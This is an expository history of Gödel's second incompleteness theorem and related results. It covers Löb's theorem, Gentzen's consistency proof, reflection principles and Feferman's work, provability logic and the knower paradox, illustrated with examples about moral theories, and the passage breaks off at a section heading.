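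PA's induction axioms do not exclude such objects, so no formula of arithmetic can be true of the ordinary numbers in the structure and of nothing else. Such a formula would hold of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it held of n, so by induction it would hold of everything in the structure, including c. The structure also shows where the induction step for Con(PA) fails. Let c be the smallest number in it that satisfies "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". Then c − 1 does not satisfy this formula, but c does.

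The same construction works for any sentence. If a moral theory is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "this massacre has a proof of permissibility in the original theory". The axiom may be false, but the original theory cannot refute it. Some logicians have since proposed that a uniform method for proving all the instances should count as a consistency proof.

### Henkin's question

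In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin considered a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. H is in a sense the opposite of Gödel's sentence. Henkin asked whether T proves H or whether H is independent, meaning that T neither proves nor refutes it.

Gödel's reasoning does not settle whether T proves H. If T proves H, then H is true, and if T does not prove H, then H is false. Neither case leads to a contradiction. The English sentence "this sentence is true" is similarly puzzling, since we can call it true or false without contradicting ourselves.

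Henkin did not ask whether T might refute H. Halbach and Visser suggest that he had probably ruled this out. If T refuted H, it would prove that H is unprovable (¬□H), but a consistent T never proves that any sentence is unprovable. They also note that he did not ask about every sentence equivalent to its own provability. That question would have had an easy but uninteresting positive example, 0 = 0, since T proves it and also proves that it is provable.

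Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability. He accepted any formula P(x) such that T proves P(⌜φ⌝) exactly when it proves φ. As we saw, "x is provable and x ≠ t" meets this condition for a suitable term t and yields a sentence that T refutes. Henkin gave a simple example with the opposite result. Let t name the sentence "t = t or t is provable", and let the provability formula be "x = t or x is provable". The sentence named by t then asserts its own provability, and T proves it because t = t.

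In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "x is provable or is equal to t" expresses something different from "x is provable", even though the two formulas are true of the same sentences. Kreisel had not settled the question for the standard formula, "some number codes a proof of x".

The formula "x is provable and x ≠ t", which yields the refutable sentence, can also be rejected because it violates the derivability condition D2. Let B be the refutable sentence, and take D2 with 0 = 0 as φ and B as ψ. T proves that the formula holds of 0 = 0 but not of B. If D2 held for the formula, T could prove that the formula does not hold of 0 = 0 → B, and hence that 0 = 0 → B is unprovable in the standard sense. A consistent T cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable, so D2 fails.

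According to *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson (2026)*, Kreisel later changed his mind and came to hold that a formula is a sensible provability predicate only if the theory can verify conditions like these.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb answered Henkin's question for the standard formula in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam in 1954, and published the answer a year later. In the printed version, Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved a more general result that a referee had suggested to him:

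If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Henkin's sentence is a special case. T proves H ↔ □H, and therefore □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

For the proof, suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Apply the fixed-point lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then φ". The result is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). T then proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ) (fixed-point lemma)
2. □(L → (□L → φ)) (D1)
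3. □L → □(□L → φ) (D2)
4. □L → (□□L → □φ) (D2 again)
5. □L → □□L (D3)
6. □L → □φ (lines 4 and 5)
7. □L → φ (line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ)
8. L (line 7 and the fixed-point lemma)
9. □L (line 8 and D1)
10. φ (lines 7 and 9)

The first six lines hold for every φ and show that if L had a proof, φ would have one too. The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, where it lets T derive φ from "φ is provable".

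At the referee's suggestion, Löb added that the same argument produces a paradox in English if we replace "provable" with "true". Let A be any sentence, such as "Santa Claus exists", the example in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. Let B be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, and since B is true, so is A. We have shown that if B is true, then so is A. This is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true, even when A is "Santa Claus exists".

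In English we infer A from "A is true" without further justification, but the corresponding step in T, from □φ to φ, needs its own proof. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't produce a contradiction, but it shows that T can prove □φ → φ only when T proves φ.

### What a theory can prove about the correctness of its own verdicts

The sentences □φ → φ, one for each φ, together state that everything T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. If T does prove φ, it trivially proves □φ → φ too, because a conditional follows from its conclusion.

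Suppose a moral theory proves that lying is wrong but leaves open whether eating meat is wrong. It proves "if this theory proves that lying is wrong, then lying is wrong", but this adds nothing to what it already proves about lying. It does not prove "if this theory proves that eating meat is wrong, then eating meat is wrong". Someone who hopes the theory can show that its future conclusions can be trusted would find this second conditional useful, because it concerns a question for which they have not yet found a proof. But until they know whether the theory proves that eating meat is wrong, they do not know whether it proves the conditional.

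The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems (2023)* notes that one can therefore prove Löb's theorem first and derive Gödel's second theorem as a corollary.

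We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to T produces no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Since ¬φ contradicts T, T proves φ.

### A rule that applies only to theorems

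Löb's theorem is easy to misstate. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set a puzzle about this in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008). The deduction theorem of classical logic states that if we can prove F from E, then E → F is a theorem. Applied to Löb's theorem, it seems to give (□φ → φ) → φ for every φ. Let φ be 2 = 1, and suppose it has no proof. Then □φ is false, so □φ → φ is true, and it seems to follow that 2 = 1.

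The mistake is in the use of D1, which lets us infer □φ when φ is a theorem, but not when φ is only assumed. If we merely assume □φ → φ, then L on line 8 depends on that assumption, and T may have no proof of L, so line 9 doesn't follow. D1 to D3 do not imply the general principle φ → □φ, which would mean that every truth is provable.

The correct formalization of Löb's theorem within T has boxes on both sides, and T proves it in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. When φ is 0 = 1, the formula states that if T proves its own consistency, then T is inconsistent. T therefore proves a version of the second incompleteness theorem about itself. Gödel's theorem allows this because the result is conditional.

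### A theory that asserts its own consistency

We can add PA's consistency, Con(PA), to PA as an axiom. The resulting theory is consistent if PA is sound, but the axiom concerns only the consistency of PA, not that of the new theory.

To obtain an axiom about the enlarged theory, apply the fixed-point lemma to the formula "PA with sentence number x added as an axiom is consistent". This gives a sentence Φ such that PA proves Φ ↔ Con(PA + Φ). The theory PA + Φ then has its own consistency as an axiom:

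1. PA + Φ proves Φ, because Φ is one of its axioms.
2. It proves Φ ↔ Con(PA + Φ), because it contains PA.
3. It therefore proves Con(PA + Φ).
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent.

Adding Φ to PA leads to a contradiction, so PA proves ¬Φ. This is not a paradox, because Φ is equivalent to the claim that PA + Φ is consistent, and that claim is false.

An axiom of this kind would ruin a moral theory too. Suppose we add to a sensible theory containing PA an axiom stating that the theory, with this axiom included, is consistent. The axiom mentions no moral question, but the resulting theory is inconsistent and therefore proves every statement in its language, including that every massacre is permissible. A stronger axiom scheme, stating that everything the enlarged theory proves is true, has the same effect, because one instance states that if the theory proves 0 = 1, then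 0 = 1, which implies that the theory is consistent.

### Silence is not doubt

A consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency. PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA) is an example. The axiom states that PA is inconsistent, and the larger theory can prove that any contradiction derivable in PA is also derivable in the larger theory.

If PA is 1-consistent, it proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency. For each number, PA proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, so a 1-consistent PA does not also prove that some number does.

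PA's failure to prove Con(PA) is different from a person's doubt that PA is consistent. A person who doubts it thinks that a contradiction might turn up, whereas PA has no degrees of confidence. If PA is consistent, we should expect it not to prove Con(PA). Even before Gödel, one could say that a proof of Con(PA) in PA would not make PA's consistency more likely. The second theorem shows that such a proof would mean PA is inconsistent.

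A mathematician can therefore be certain that PA is consistent without disagreeing with anything PA proves. She can also prove Con(PA) in stronger theories. Similarly, a moral theory that fails to prove "this theory never permits a massacre" may still prove that no massacre is permissible, and the missing proof does not weaken that conclusion.

### Which parts computers have checked

Proving D3 takes long calculations, so the second theorem is well suited to a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formalized proof. Saitou and Noguchi trace this work back to Natarajan Shankar, who started on the incompleteness theorems in 1986. Russell O'Connor later formalized the second theorem but took several of the required facts as axioms. Lawrence Paulson gave a full proof, but for a theory of finite sets instead of numbers.

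A shorter task is to check the derivation of the theorem while assuming the derivability conditions. A contributor named BJ (2019) did this for Boolos's version in Metamath, a database of computer-checked proofs. This confirms the short argument but does not show that a particular provability formula meets the conditions, which is the laborious part.

Saitou and Noguchi supplied that part in the proof assistant Lean 4. They finished the proofs of both incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and described the work in a September 2026 paper. To their knowledge, it is the first full mechanization done entirely within arithmetic. Their version of the second theorem covers PA and weaker theories, down to one that allows induction only for formulas stating that some number has a property a computer can check. They also checked Löb's theorem and its formalized version. Janis Bailitis had already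 checked Löb's theorem in two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq.

Saitou and Noguchi reasoned about an arbitrary structure in which the axioms hold, possibly one with non-standard numbers. If a sentence is true in every such structure, the completeness theorem guarantees that it has a formal proof. This let them avoid working with a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean, as a direct approach would have required. They also proved in Lean that PA is consistent, so their results apply to PA without further assumptions. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because Lean's logic is stronger than PA.

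Some related results remain unchecked. Saitou and Noguchi have not yet mechanized the definitions of truth for arithmetical sentences of limited complexity. For theories whose axioms a computer can list but not necessarily recognize, they have proved the second theorem only for the consistency of an equivalent theory with different axioms. Lean also cannot determine whether the formula labelled Con(T) expresses consistency. Somebody has to read the formula and judge what it means, as in the dispute between Henkin and Kreisel.

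## 1936 to 1976: trusting a theory from outside, one step at a time

The second incompleteness theorem allows other theories to prove that PA is consistent. PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom proves this in one line, but that would persuade nobody who had doubts. Set theory gives a more informative proof: PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so it never proves 0 = 1. But set theory assumes far more than PA, so anyone who doubts PA should doubt set theory at least as much. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen, a logician in Hilbert's circle at Göttingen, found a proof that needs just one assumption beyond elementary methods.

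### Gentzen's proof

Suppose there were a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Gentzen showed how to simplify it step by step until it contains no induction and no "for all" or "there is". The result would be a proof of 0 = 1 by plain calculation, and it is easy to see that no such proof exists.

A typical step removes a use of induction. Suppose the proof shows by induction that every number has property F, but later uses only F(3). We can replace the induction with F(0) and the conditionals "if F(0) then F(1)", "if F(1) then F(2)" and "if F(2) then F(3)". But the argument for the induction step now appears three times, along with any inductions inside it. The proof is now longer and may contain more inductions than before, so it isn't obvious that the simplification ever ends.

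Zach explains how to settle such questions with a smaller problem, deriving 3 + (10 + 1) = 14 from the axioms for addition. He gives each stage a pair of numbers as its weight. The first is the number of plus signs, and the second is the sum of the numerals to the right of a plus sign. The weight starts at (2, 1). Rewriting 10 + 1 as the successor of 10 + 0 lowers it to (2, 0), and working out 10 + 0 leaves 3 + 11, with weight (1, 11). This weight is lower even though the second number rose from 0 to 11, because we compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. A falling sequence of pairs must end, because the first number can fall only finitely many times, and the second can fall only finitely many times in between.

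Logicians write the pair (2, 1) as ω·2 + 1, where ω (omega) comes after all the ordinary numbers. Gentzen needed weights that also contain powers stacked to any finite height, such as ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). These expressions name ordinals, which measure the lengths of orderings, and ε₀ (epsilon-zero) is the first ordinal after all of them. Each expression is finite, and a computer can determine which of two is smaller.

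According to *Goodstein revisited* (2014), Gentzen defined the simplification steps and showed that PA is consistent if they always end. To show that they do end, he assumed that induction works along the whole ordering of weights below ε₀. This assumption implies that no computable sequence of weights can decrease forever.

### What the extra assumption adds

Gentzen's assumption is about an ordering of expressions and mentions neither proofs nor PA, so it does not simply restate the conclusion. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) points out that Gentzen applied the long induction only to properties that a computer can check, and that his other methods were finitary. PA's own induction axioms, by contrast, cover formulas with any number of alternations between "for all" and "there is". Someone who distrusts induction on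 such complicated formulas can therefore follow Gentzen's proof without first granting what they doubt.

However, the assumption is stronger than the conclusion. PA proves that it is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, which is a stronger property than consistency. A doubter could reject the assumption for that reason, and logicians disagree about whether it counts as elementary in Hilbert's sense. Zach reports that Tait put the limit of finitary reasoning at ω^ω, far below ε₀, while Gaisi Takeuti tried to justify induction up to ε₀ by finitary means.

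PA proves the same induction principle up to ω^ω, up to ω^(ω^ω), and up to every other ordinal below ε₀, provided we write the ordinals in the standard way. But PA also proves that induction up to ε₀ implies Con(PA), which it cannot prove, so it cannot prove induction up to ε₀ either. PA again proves every instance of a universal claim without proving the claim itself. *Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021) explains why the separate proofs cannot be combined into one: each taller stack of powers requires induction on a more complicated formula, and no single formula of arithmetic can replace them all.

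Gentzen's proof also covers some moral theories. Suppose PA with the added axiom "no massacre is permissible" proved that some massacre is permissible. Replacing every clause "x is permissible" in that proof with the false equation 0 = 1 would turn the moral axiom into a statement PA already proves, and the last line into 0 = 1. PA would then be inconsistent. Anyone who accepts Gentzen's assumption can rule this out, and so can prove that the moral theory never proves a massacre permissible, which the theory cannot prove about itself. But a parallel argument shows that a theory with the axiom "every massacre is permissible" never proves a massacre impermissible.

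### Adding trust in a theory as an axiom

A more direct way to strengthen a theory T is to add the scheme stating that whatever T proves is true, which logicians call a reflection principle. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, distinguish two versions:

- Local reflection consists of the sentences Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, one for each sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection consists of the sentences "for every x, Prov_T(⌜φ(x)⌝) → φ(x)", one for each formula φ(x). Here ⌜φ(x)⌝ is the number of the sentence we get by putting the numeral for x into the formula.

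Adding either scheme to T gives a theory that proves Con(T), because both schemes include the reflection sentence for 0 = 1, which is equivalent to Con(T). Uniform reflection includes it as a case where the formula has no free variable.

Uniform reflection can do more, because it leads from "T proves every instance" to the universal sentence. Let φ(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves "for every x, φ(x) is provable in T", and the proof has two cases. If x does not code such a proof, φ(x) can be proved in T by calculation. If x does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(x). But if T is consistent, it does not prove "for every x, φ(x)", because that sentence is Con(T). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses the same formula to show that "each A(x) is provable" does not imply "it is provable that every x has A".

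Local reflection reaches Con(T) by the other route, but in general it lets us derive provable instances only one at a time. Suppose a moral theory numbers all promises and proves that, for every x, it can prove "breaking promise x is wrong". Local reflection lets us derive that breaking promise 1 is wrong, that breaking promise 2 is wrong, and so on, while uniform reflection lets us derive the universal claim that breaking any promise is wrong. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) cites the view that uniform reflection is a formal counterpart of the ω-rule, which allows one to infer a universal sentence from infinitely many premises, one for each number. Nobody could write out such an inference, but a finite proof can establish that all the premises are provable.

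The enlarged theory is still a formal system containing PA. So if it is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, and it does not prove all the reflection sentences about itself. It proves the reflection sentences about T, but we need another addition to prove all those about the enlarged theory.

Adding reflection is safe if T is sound, because then all the new sentences are true. If T is merely consistent, adding reflection can produce a contradiction. For example, PA with the axiom ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so it becomes inconsistent when we add reflection. Adding reflection need not expose a moral error, however. PA with the axiom "every promise may be broken" stays consistent, because we can describe a world with the ordinary numbers in which every promise may be broken, and all the reflection sentences are true there.

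### Turing's ordinal logics

In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when we repeat such additions. In modern terms, T₀ is PA, T₁ is T₀ with local reflection for T₀, T₂ is T₁ with local reflection for T₁, and so on. We can collect the axioms of all these theories into one theory, T_ω, add reflection for T_ω to get T_(ω+1), and continue through larger ordinals. Turing called such sequences ordinal logics.

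He found that T_(ω+1) can already prove any true universal claim whose instances a computer can check. But for each claim, we have to choose a suitable description of the steps. No single description works for all of them, because such a description would give a consistent formal system that proves every true claim of this kind, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

A single step shows the idea behind Turing's proof. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can write a program that prints the axioms of PA while it searches for a counterexample, and also prints 0 = 1 as an axiom if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program prints exactly the axioms of PA. If we add to PA the sentence that the axioms this program prints are consistent, we can prove the conjecture, because a counterexample would have put 0 = 1 among them.

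So PA together with a statement of "its" consistency proves Goldbach's conjecture, if the conjecture is true. But this doesn't help us find out whether it is true, because we can be sure that the list describes PA, and that the added sentence is as trustworthy as Con(PA), only if we already know there is no counterexample. Turing put a similar clause into the program that lists the steps leading up to ω.

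### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that longer sequences would prove every true arithmetical sentence. In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman showed that this is false for local reflection but true for uniform reflection. For each true arithmetical sentence, some way of repeating uniform reflection, starting from PA, leads to a proof of that sentence.

Feferman's own proof is notoriously difficult, and Pakhomov and colleagues give a shorter one:

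1. For each arithmetical sentence φ, one can construct a computable ordering that is a well-ordering, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence, exactly if φ is true.
2. PA together with induction along that ordering proves φ.
3. Repeating uniform reflection along the ordering, with one more step at the end, yields a theory that proves induction along the ordering. This step uses Löb's theorem.

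For a universal claim like Goldbach's conjecture, the ordering in step 1 can be simple. The numbers keep their usual order as long as no counterexample turns up. If one does, all later numbers go above the earlier ones, in reverse order. The ordering is then 0, 1, 2, … if the conjecture is true, and contains an infinite descent if it is false.

None of these steps assumes that φ is true. We could apply the construction to a false sentence, even 0 = 1, and get a sequence of reflections that "proves" it. The only difference is that the ordering would not be a well-ordering when the sentence is false. To trust the result, we have to know that the ordering has no infinite descent, and by step 1 this amounts to knowing that φ is true.

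Choosing one path in advance for all sentences does not help either. Repeated uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth along some paths through the computable ordinals, with one description for each ordinal. But identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, as *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes, so Feferman thought these results had limited epistemic significance.

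Pakhomov and colleagues also worked out how long the sequences must be. If φ begins with "for all" and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is", an ordering of length ω^n + 1 is enough. All arithmetical truths therefore appear before ω^ω, so the length of the sequence is a poor measure of how hard a sentence is to prove. It becomes a useful measure if we allow only natural descriptions of the ordinals, meaning ones that nobody has designed around the sentence.

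Feferman's theorem covers only arithmetical sentences, and a moral theory often can't settle every moral question by repeatedly adding trust in itself. Suppose a theory consists of PA and the axiom "lying is wrong", and nothing in it bears on eating meat. We can then describe two worlds with the ordinary numbers in which the theory's axioms are true, but eating meat is wrong in only one of them. Everything the theory proves is true in both worlds, so all the reflection sentences are too. The same holds for the next theory and for every later one along a genuine well-ordering, so none of them proves either that eating meat is wrong or that it isn't.

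### A consistency sentence that PA can prove

Feferman had shown in 1960 that changing the description of a theory's axioms can also make its consistency easy to prove. His construction uses the fact, which Cheng mentions in a footnote, that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms separately. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the general statement that every finite set of its axioms is consistent. Any proof of 0 = 1 in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so the general statement would imply Con(PA).

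Feferman described the axioms of PA in roughly this way. A sentence counts as an axiom if it is one of the usual axioms of PA and the usual axioms with Gödel numbers up to its own are jointly consistent. If PA is consistent, every usual axiom meets the second condition, so the description picks out exactly the usual axioms. Let Con*(PA) be the sentence "No proof from the axioms, described this way, ends in 0 = 1."

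PA proves Con*(PA) easily. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, and one of them would have the largest number. By the description, that axiom is consistent with all the earlier ones, so no such proof can exist.

Gödel's theorem still holds. If PA is consistent, Con*(PA) and Con(PA) are about the same axioms, but PA does not prove that they are. PA proves only that its axioms are consistent up to the point where they stop being consistent, which would be true of any list of axioms. The derivation of the second theorem fails for Con*(PA) because the new provability formula violates D3. Confirming that a sentence is an axiom in Feferman's sense requires knowing that no contradiction follows from the axioms up to it, and no calculation can check that for every possible proof.

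The same device would let anyone certify a list of moral principles. We could define the "official theory" to include a principle on the list only if that principle and all the earlier ones together never prove a massacre permissible. If the first six principles together pass this test but adding the seventh makes them fail, the official theory ends with the sixth. We can then prove that the official theory never permits a massacre, but the proof gives no reason to trust the list because it works whatever is on it.

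Rosser's formula has a similar effect. Under it, a proof of a sentence counts only if no refutation has a smaller number. A consistent T has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, and T also proves that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of 0 = 1. So T proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense.

Kogure and Kurahashi (2025), in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*, therefore treat Gödel's second theorem as a family of results, each about a particular wording of consistency and particular conditions on provability. For some unusual provability formulas, even familiar definitions of consistency are not equivalent, because a theory can prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable without proving, for every φ, that φ and ¬φ are not both provable. But they also cite a result of Richard Montague's which implies that no provability formula, however unusual, lets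 a consistent theory prove □φ → φ for every φ.

### Provability logic

For the standard formula, logicians have found all the general laws of provability that we can state with □ and words such as "not" and "if … then". They form a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters that stand for arbitrary sentences, the usual logical signs, a sign ⊥ for a contradiction, and □ for "is provable". It has three kinds of axioms:

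- all formulas that are true by propositional logic alone, such as A → A
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL also has two rules, modus ponens and the step from a theorem A to □A, which is the counterpart of D1. The last axiom is the formalized version of Löb's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared as a principle about □ in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not discuss arithmetic.

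The condition D3, □A → □□A, is missing from the list because GL can derive it. Write B for "A and □A":

1. A → (□B → B). Given A, we need only □A to get B, and □B implies □A.
2. □A → □(□B → B). This follows from line 1 by the second rule and the second axiom.
3. □(□B → B) → □B. This is the last axiom, applied to B.
4. □A → □B. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □A → □□A. B implies □A, so □B implies □□A.

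In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for PA. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence we get by replacing its letters with arithmetical sentences and □ with the standard provability formula. GL therefore already includes every law of this kind.

We can test whether GL proves a formula by using diagrams of "worlds" connected by arrows. In these diagrams, □A is true at a world if A is true at every world its arrows lead to. The worlds form a finite tree, and each world has arrows to all its descendants but not to itself. GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such diagram. For example, GL doesn't prove □p → p, because the formula fails at a world with no outgoing arrows where p is false. At that world, □p is trivially true because there are no worlds at which p has to hold.

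Likewise, □p ∨ □¬p ("p is provable or its negation is") fails at a world with arrows to two others if p is true at only one of them. Solovay's proof shows how to turn any diagram in which a formula fails into arithmetical sentences that, when substituted for the formula's letters, give a statement PA does not prove. Here, this gives an instance of Gödel's first theorem, since PA can neither prove nor refute the sentence substituted for p. If it could do either, it could also prove □p ∨ □¬p for that sentence.

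GL also shows which self-referential sentences can be replaced by ones without self-reference. In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that if every occurrence of p in a condition lies inside a □, then exactly one formula, up to equivalence, satisfies the condition, and we can compute a form of it that contains no self-reference. Gödel's sentence, "this sentence is unprovable", is equivalent to Con(T), Henkin's sentence to 0 = 0, and the sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem, "if this sentence is provable, then φ", to □φ → φ.

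Saitou and Noguchi finished checking Solovay's theorem in Lean in April 2025. The theorem holds for many theories besides PA, including any 1-consistent moral theory that contains PA. Such moral theories therefore have the same general laws about their own provability, whether they impose duties or permit everything, and a computer can decide whether any proposed law is one of them.

The decision procedure covers only laws without "for all" and "there is". In 1986 Valery Vardanyan proved that if formulas can combine these with □, no program can even list the laws that PA proves in every case, so no formal system proves exactly those laws.

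## 1951 to 1988: from provability to knowledge and belief about one's own theory

If PA is sound, the sentence "if φ is provable, then φ" is true for every φ, but by Löb's theorem PA proves it only when it already proves φ. Knowledge seems different, because anyone who understands the word "know" can see that nobody can know a falsehood, and so that "if someone knows φ, then φ" holds for every φ. In 1960 the logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed that our knowing this principle leads to a contradiction.

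### The knower paradox

Kaplan and Montague started from a puzzle about a surprise examination. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week, and that on the morning of the exam the students will not know that it is that day. The students argue that the exam can't be on Friday, because by Friday morning they would know. That makes Thursday the last possible day, so the same argument rules out Thursday, and so on back to Monday. As Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, explains, the paradox arises if we take the announcement to be partly about itself: either there will be such an exam, or you cannot know what I am telling you now. Later discussions mostly drop the exam and keep a sentence like this one:

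Nobody knows that this sentence is true.

If the sentence is false, then somebody knows that it is true. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the sentence must be true. But anyone who has followed this proof knows that the sentence is true. So somebody does know it, and the sentence is false.

Gödel's sentence G has the same form, with "provable" in place of "known", but it causes no contradiction. The argument above relied on the principle that whatever anyone knows is true. A consistent theory does not prove the corresponding principle about its own proofs, so it cannot use this argument to prove G.

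### Montague's theorem

In 1963 Montague turned the paradox into a theorem. Take a theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, and let K be a predicate of its language, so that K⌜φ⌝ can express "someone knows φ". Suppose that the theory proves K⌜φ⌝ → φ for every sentence φ, and that whenever it proves φ, it also proves K⌜φ⌝. Then it is inconsistent. The fixed-point lemma gives a sentence g that is equivalent to ¬K⌜g⌝, and the theory proves:

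1. K⌜g⌝ → g (what someone knows is true)
2. g → ¬K⌜g⌝ (fixed-point lemma)
3. ¬K⌜g⌝ (by lines 1 and 2, K⌜g⌝ would imply its own denial)
4. g (line 3 and the fixed-point lemma)
5. K⌜g⌝ (the theory has proved g, so K applies to it)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other.

The proof does not depend on what K means. Montague was also interested in necessity, and the theorem applies equally to an infallible moral authority's approval. Suppose a moral theory has a predicate for what an ideal judge approves. The theory is inconsistent if it implies, for each sentence in its language, that the sentence is true if the judge approves it, and also implies that she approves each of the theory's own theorems. The contradiction comes from a sentence about the judge's approvals, so it arises whatever moral views she holds.

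The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) proves a version in which K need apply only to the theorems of arithmetic, each sentence of the form K⌜φ⌝ → φ, and whatever follows from these by modus ponens, rather than to every theorem. Lines 1 to 4 then hold with "someone knows that" in front of each. A truth predicate of the kind Tarski ruled out would meet all these conditions, so Montague's theorem generalizes Tarski's. Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* uses the paradox to argue against the possibility of omniscience. If a being knew all truths and only truths, the predicate "the being knows x" would behave exactly like a truth predicate.

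### Which assumption to give up

Jerzak lists three assumptions behind the paradox: that knowledge implies truth, that we can know it does, and that we can extend our knowledge by deduction from a single known premise, using ordinary logic and arithmetic. Hardly anyone rejects the first. Stephen Maitzen rejected the assumption about deduction in 1998. Charles Cross defended it in 2001 and argued instead that we cannot know that knowledge implies truth. Gabriel Uzquiano replied in 2004 that the assumption about deduction might be at fault.

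Both ways out have a drawback, though a smaller one than it may seem. If we deny that we can know that knowledge implies truth, we need to deny it only for g. We could still know that if someone knows lying is wrong, then lying is wrong. If we give up deduction, we have to accept that someone can know a premise, follow a proof of a few lines and still not know the conclusion. Fatigue or a poor memory could explain such a failure, but as Jerzak points out, it is hard to see why the nature of knowledge should require it.

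Jerzak keeps all three assumptions and changes the logic. Besides true (1) and false (0), a sentence can have the value ½, as g does. Line 3 above no longer follows, because a K⌜g⌝ that implies its own denial might have the value ½ instead of being false. The drawback is that "not-A or A" is no longer true for every A. Jerzak finds this plausible for everyday talk about knowledge. For mathematical knowledge, he thinks its plausibility depends on unresolved questions about the limits of idealized deduction.

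We can also keep classical logic and apply the principles about knowledge to fewer sentences. In 1988 Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved that this restores consistency if we use only "regular" sentences, in which K applies to the name of a particular regular formula and never to a variable that ranges over sentences. Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, gives a different proof. To find out whether K⌜φ⌝ holds, we look at φ, which has one fewer layer of K. A regular sentence has finitely many layers, so we can settle the truth of all such sentences from the bottom up. The knower sentence g is not regular, because it refers to itself by applying K to whatever Gödel number a calculation produces.

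Regular sentences can still make universal claims. In one of Bolander's examples, one person believes that another has correct beliefs about when a train departs: for every time t, if the other believes that the train leaves at t, then it does. A moral counterpart is "for every promise, if I know that breaking it is wrong, then breaking it is wrong". I can consistently believe and know this, because it generalizes over promises and mentions only one formula, "breaking x is wrong". "Every sentence I know is true" generalizes over sentences, so the consistency proof does not cover it. In 1998 Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the proof to sentences that generalize over a limited stock of sentences, which in Bolander's version are the regular ones.

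### Thomason's theorem about belief

People can believe falsehoods, so we might expect belief to escape the paradox. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that it does not. Consider an ideal believer who meets these conditions:

- She believes every theorem of Robinson arithmetic.
- She believes whatever follows by modus ponens from things she believes.
- If she believes φ, she believes that she believes φ.
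- She never believes a contradiction.
- For every φ, she believes "if I believe φ, then φ".

Let g be a sentence that arithmetic proves equivalent to "I do not believe g". By the last condition, she believes "if I believe g, then g". This and the equivalence imply "I do not believe g", so she believes that, and therefore she believes g. But then she also believes that she believes g, which contradicts her belief that she does not. Cross (2001) sums up the result in *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* as showing that an ideal believer of this kind with consistent beliefs cannot even believe Robinson arithmetic.

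Nowhere did we assume that her beliefs are true. We assumed only that she believes each of them would be, and even this is more than a contradiction requires. Roy Cook, in a column for Oxford University Press (2017), considers the sentence S, "It is not the case that I believe S". His believer draws the consequences of her beliefs, believes what she can prove, and has consistent beliefs. She is also aware of what she believes, or else of what she does not believe. Take the case where she is aware of what she believes:

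1. Suppose I believe S. Then I believe what follows from it, that I do not believe S.
2. I also notice that I believe S, so I have contradictory beliefs.
3. But my beliefs are consistent, so I do not believe S.
4. This is just what S states, so I have proved S, and I believe it.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. The proof of S assumes that her beliefs are consistent, so she can come to believe S from this proof only if she believes that assumption. Likewise, a consistent theory becomes inconsistent if we add the claim that the resulting theory is consistent.

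### Smullyan's reasoners

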